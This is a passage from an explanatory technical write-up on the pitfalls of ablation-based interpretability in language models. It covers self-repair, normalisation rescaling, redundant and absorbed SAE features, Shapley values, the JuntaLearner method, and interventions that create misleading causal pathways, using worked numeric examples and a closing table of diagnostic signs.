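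McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the predicted token. They named this compensation by later layers the Hydra effect.

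Some later MLPs also responded to the ablation by lowering the logit of the predicted token less than they did in the intact model. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was early, and MLPs accounted for almost all of it by layer 23 of 32.

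The same ablation score can mean different things depending on whether an attention layer or an MLP responds. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the attention layer removes both effects and lowers the logit by 0.3, which accurately measures the layer's net contribution. If instead a backup layer adds 0.7 only after the ablation, the logit also falls by 0.3, even though the attention layer contributed the full 1 in the original run.

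Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without dropout. They speculate that gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, which would make backups useful, but they did not test this.

### How large and how regular self-repair is

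Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of the models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, direct effect and ablation effect had no clear correlation. On some tokens, later parts of the model overcompensated, so removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation score by a fixed factor.

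One cause is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the divisor falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the head's effect. Using a logit difference as the output measure reduces this problem. If the difference is 3 and the head's direct effect on it is 0.5, the difference changes by 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45.

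Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers, rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the divisor fell on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, 99% with the mean, and 100% with zero. They suggest avoiding zero ablation for heads, or freezing the divisor during ablation.

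Another cause of repair is a small number of MLP neurons that partly cancel the head's contribution and cancel less of it when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest response restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the selected tokens. These neurons vary between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher can't simply exclude the same neurons on every prompt.

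Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a running estimate of the final answer. If one head fails to do a job, the signal that the job needs doing stays in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. As evidence, they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 the internal state that the usual name-copying heads receive, and the backups began copying names. But they also report informally that heads that look back at the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to undergo self-repair.

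Partial self-repair makes components' scores too low, but the most important components usually still stand out because they matter far more than the rest. The main risk is missing borderline components, or components in cases like P and Q, where the repair is complete.

### Evidence on SAE features

The self-repair studies above ablated heads or layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features also have backups. Cho and colleagues provide related evidence by ablating single-token features. After removing a feature, they applied the unembedding to the edited state at the same layer and checked the rank of the feature's token. They counted the token as recovered if its average rank was at most twice its original value or at most 5.

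The recovery rate was 62% to 71% for the SAEs on Gemma models, except for one set on Gemma-3-1B, where it was 91%. It was 96% to 98% for the SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B and a related DeepSeek model. Cho and colleagues conclude that features in the Llama SAEs are locally redundant, meaning that other features in the same state supply the same information.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from different language models, so the difference could be due to either the SAE or the model. A token also counts as recovered even if it falls from first to fifth. Despite the high recovery rate in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating its single-token features lowered their tokens' final logits significantly more than ablating the controls did in 31 of 32 layers.

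### Removing features in groups

The most direct way to find interactions is to remove features together. Testing every pair takes 4,950 runs for 100 candidates and about 2 million for 2,000. Pairwise tests can still miss an interaction among three features, because if any one of them can supply the answer, removing two doesn't change the prediction. Testing every group of three takes 161,700 runs for 100 candidates.

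Ablating features with similar directions or meanings as one group takes far fewer runs. This catches near-duplicates but misses substitutes that look unrelated and backups that are off in the original run. To look for backups, a researcher can remove the strongest feature, run the model again, and check which later features become more active. In the earlier example, Q would rise from 0 to 3. This check takes one forward pass for each feature removed, plus a backward pass to recalculate the attributions. The researcher can then remove the feature and its suspected backup together.

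### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the output among features that interact. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. With n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [m(S ∪ {i}) − m(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and m(S) is the output with every feature outside S ablated. This is the same as restoring the features one at a time, recording how much i adds to the output, and averaging over every possible order.

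In the original five-feature model, C adds 3 if it comes before D and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 1.5. The values are 1 for A, 4 for B, 1.5 each for C and D, and 2 for E, which sum to 10. They match the joint integrated gradients scores in this model, but the two methods can differ in others.

Shapley values sum to the full output minus the output with everything ablated, which makes them suitable for dividing up a prediction. But they don't show how features interact. Each feature in the table at the start of this section gets 1.5 points, whether the features in a pair work separately, replace each other or depend on each other. Q gets 1.5 points even though it did not contribute to the prediction, because it would have contributed if P had been absent.

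Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a run for every possible set of features, which means 32 runs for five features and about 10³⁰ for 100. Researchers can instead estimate them from random orderings of the features. With 100 features and 200 orderings, this takes about 20,000 runs, and the estimate for a feature like C would typically be off by about 0.1. Many of these runs ablate a large share of the features at once, which puts the model in states that did not occur in training.

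### A method that learns which sets matter

JuntaLearner, a method from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, tests sets of components without testing them all. It draws partly on philosophical work on causation. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw. A fact held fixed in this way is called a witness.

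In a language model, a witness is a later component that the researcher holds at its original value. For a set of components M and witnesses W,

effect of M = m(p) − m(p | do(M = values from a paired prompt, W = original values))

Holding Q at zero raises P's measured effect from 0 to 3. Witnesses don't help with C and D, because D keeps its original value when we remove C anyway. To expose that kind of redundancy, both features must be in the same set. JuntaLearner therefore combines witnesses with a search over sets:

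1. Give each candidate a trainable score. Add random noise to the scores and select the k highest.
2. Replace the selected components' activations with their values on a paired prompt, with or without witnesses, and measure the loss of output.
3. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to make sets with larger losses more likely.
4. Reduce k in stages. Large sets reveal joint effects, and smaller ones help to separate the members of a good set.
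5. Rank the candidates using the gradients recorded during training.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks per model. In the table, "loss when removed" is one minus the completeness ratio, and the last column subtracts the average damage to other tasks. Each figure is an average over sets of different sizes, weighted toward small sets. Higher figures are better.

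| Method | Loss when removed | Faithfulness | Loss minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact effect of each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The top row probably overstates performance, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they report. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner clearly beat the gradient-based methods but barely beat exact ablation of one head at a time. Interactions therefore seem to have had little effect on the ranking from exact ablation on these tasks, even though they can badly distort the scores of particular heads.

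Training on sets gave better results on all three models than training the same method on single heads. But using all the available witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it improved only the score that accounts for other tasks.

The method's main advantage may be speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact ablation. On the smaller models it was 2 to 8 times slower than exact ablation. The compute it needs per training step doesn't grow with the number of candidates, which would be useful for SAEs, but the experiments did not include SAE features. With millions of candidates, the method might need many more steps to find the useful ones.

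### When one concept is spread over several features

The SAE can make a concept look unimportant by dividing it among several features. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general feature with narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "mathematics". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a less obvious problem called feature absorption. A general feature stays off in some cases where its concept is present, and a more specific feature carries the concept instead.

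Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. They found a feature that was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". On that word, a feature for "short" itself was active, and ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Its direction aligned with "starts with S" only about a fifth as strongly as the general feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that information. When they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction and repeated the ablation, the effect was no longer significant.

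The SAE's training objective explains why this happens. If "short" and "starts with S" are perpendicular directions of length one, representing both with separate features takes two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing between them needs an activation of only 1.41 to produce the same state, so a penalty on total activation favours the combined feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. When four concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly, but when one occurred only alongside another, the feature for the narrower concept absorbed the more general one.

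"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features. The paper's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely off and one specific feature has a much larger effect than any other. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved the letter information to another token.

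When a researcher averages effects over prompts, absorption can lead them to discard features that some prompts depend on. Suppose first-letter information contributes 5 logits for each of 100 words. A general feature supplies it for 80 of them, and each of the other 20 words has its own absorbing feature. The average effect is 4 for the general feature and 0.05 for each absorbing feature, so a threshold of 0.1 removes all 20 absorbing features. The remaining set keeps 80% of the total effect but supplies no first-letter information for those 20 words.

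On a single prompt, absorption mainly affects how we interpret a feature. Ablating the "short" feature gives a large and correct score, but readers may infer from its name that the model relied on the word's identity, when it actually relied on the first letter. Splitting can still weaken the scores on a single prompt if several of the narrow features are active together, because each one may fall below the threshold.

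### Effects through a route the model doesn't normally use

Redundancy and absorption can hide a real cause, but an intervention can also make something look like a cause when it isn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied experiments that replace only part of an internal state. If v is a direction of length one, the researcher takes the amount of v from a second prompt and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged:

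edited state = x + [(x₂ − x) · v] v

The problem arises when v lies between two unrelated directions. Activations differ between the prompts along the first direction, which has no effect on the output, while the second direction affects the output but has the same activation on both prompts.

Suppose the internal state has two coordinates and the output is the second one. The first prompt gives the state (1, 0) and the second gives (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both. If v is (0.71, 0.71), replacing the first state's component along v with the second state's gives (0, −1), and the output falls to −1. The edit has turned a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, which is 0 for both prompts. Replacing the whole state leaves the output at 0.

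An ordinary feature ablation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an SAE represents the state (1, 0) as a feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) and activation 1, plus an error term of (0.29, −0.71). The error term cancels the feature's contribution to the second coordinate. Zeroing only the feature changes that coordinate from 0 to −0.71, which lowers the output by 0.71. Removing both the feature and the error term leaves the output unchanged.

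Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. Later layers may read only part of the direction along which a model writes a concept. The correct direction for the concept then includes a component that has no effect on the output, so finding such a component isn't enough to reject an explanation. Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

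This criticism of the definition seems right, but the two-coordinate example remains a problem. It would be better to ask whether the model itself ever uses the difference between the prompts to change the output, whichever directions are involved.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates two groups of prompts with a direction that changes the output, even though the model doesn't use the first to control the second. Unlike in the original illusion, the model may use both directions for other purposes, so a test that looks only for inactive or disconnected directions could miss a parasite feature.

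Such a feature provably exists under fairly broad conditions. One direction must separate the two groups of prompts, another must control the output, and each group's spread must be small compared with its distance from the point where the output changes. An invertible linear map can then align the difference between the groups with the controlling direction. The resulting intervention works on every pair of prompts, but its success doesn't show whether the model itself connects the two directions.

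In a deliberately absurd test, Sutter and colleagues trained an intervention on Pythia-1B to make the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural. The intervention strongly shifted the probabilities, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one.

Their other main example is more worrying because the explanation sounds plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to represent this carry. Replacing its value with the value from a sum without a carry could change the model's answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions used in the intervention lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

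Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that backup components could be hiding a larger role, so this ablation isn't conclusive. They also mapped how the output changed across the two dimensions. The answer changed along a line perpendicular to the one separating prompts with a carry from prompts without. The carry information could also shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

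These interventions came from a search that selects for changing the output. SAE training doesn't include the output, so it doesn't directly favor such combinations. Sutter and colleagues speculate that an SAE could still merge two unrelated directions into one feature, but they did not test this. The risk is probably greater when a researcher tests thousands of features and keeps the few with the largest effects.

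### Signs of each problem

| Problem | Sign | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant features | The set is faithful, but removing it leaves much of the output | Remove likely substitutes together |
| Features that work only together | Their single effects sum to more than their joint effect | Restore them separately, then together |
| A backup | A later component contributes more after the ablation | Hold that component at its original value |
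| Cancellation by a later component | Its negative contribution shrinks after the ablation | Report the direct and total effects separately |
| Rescaling | The remaining contributions to the logits all grow by the same factor | Freeze the normalisation divisor |
| Splitting | Many similar features have small effects in the same direction | Ablate them as a group |
| Absorption | A feature is off although its concept is present and the model still uses it | Remove the concept's direction from the features that are active |
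| A misleading pathway | Replacing part of a state changes the output more than replacing all of it | Check whether the two directions vary together in ordinary runs |

None of these signs is conclusive on its own. For example, replacing a whole state may have a small effect because it also changes features that oppose the answer. The sum of single effects can also match the total output by coincidence. If one pair of features supplies 3 points when either is active, and another supplies 3 points only when both are active, the single effects are 0, 0, 3 and 3. They sum to 6, which equals the two pairs' total output, even though all four scores are misleading.
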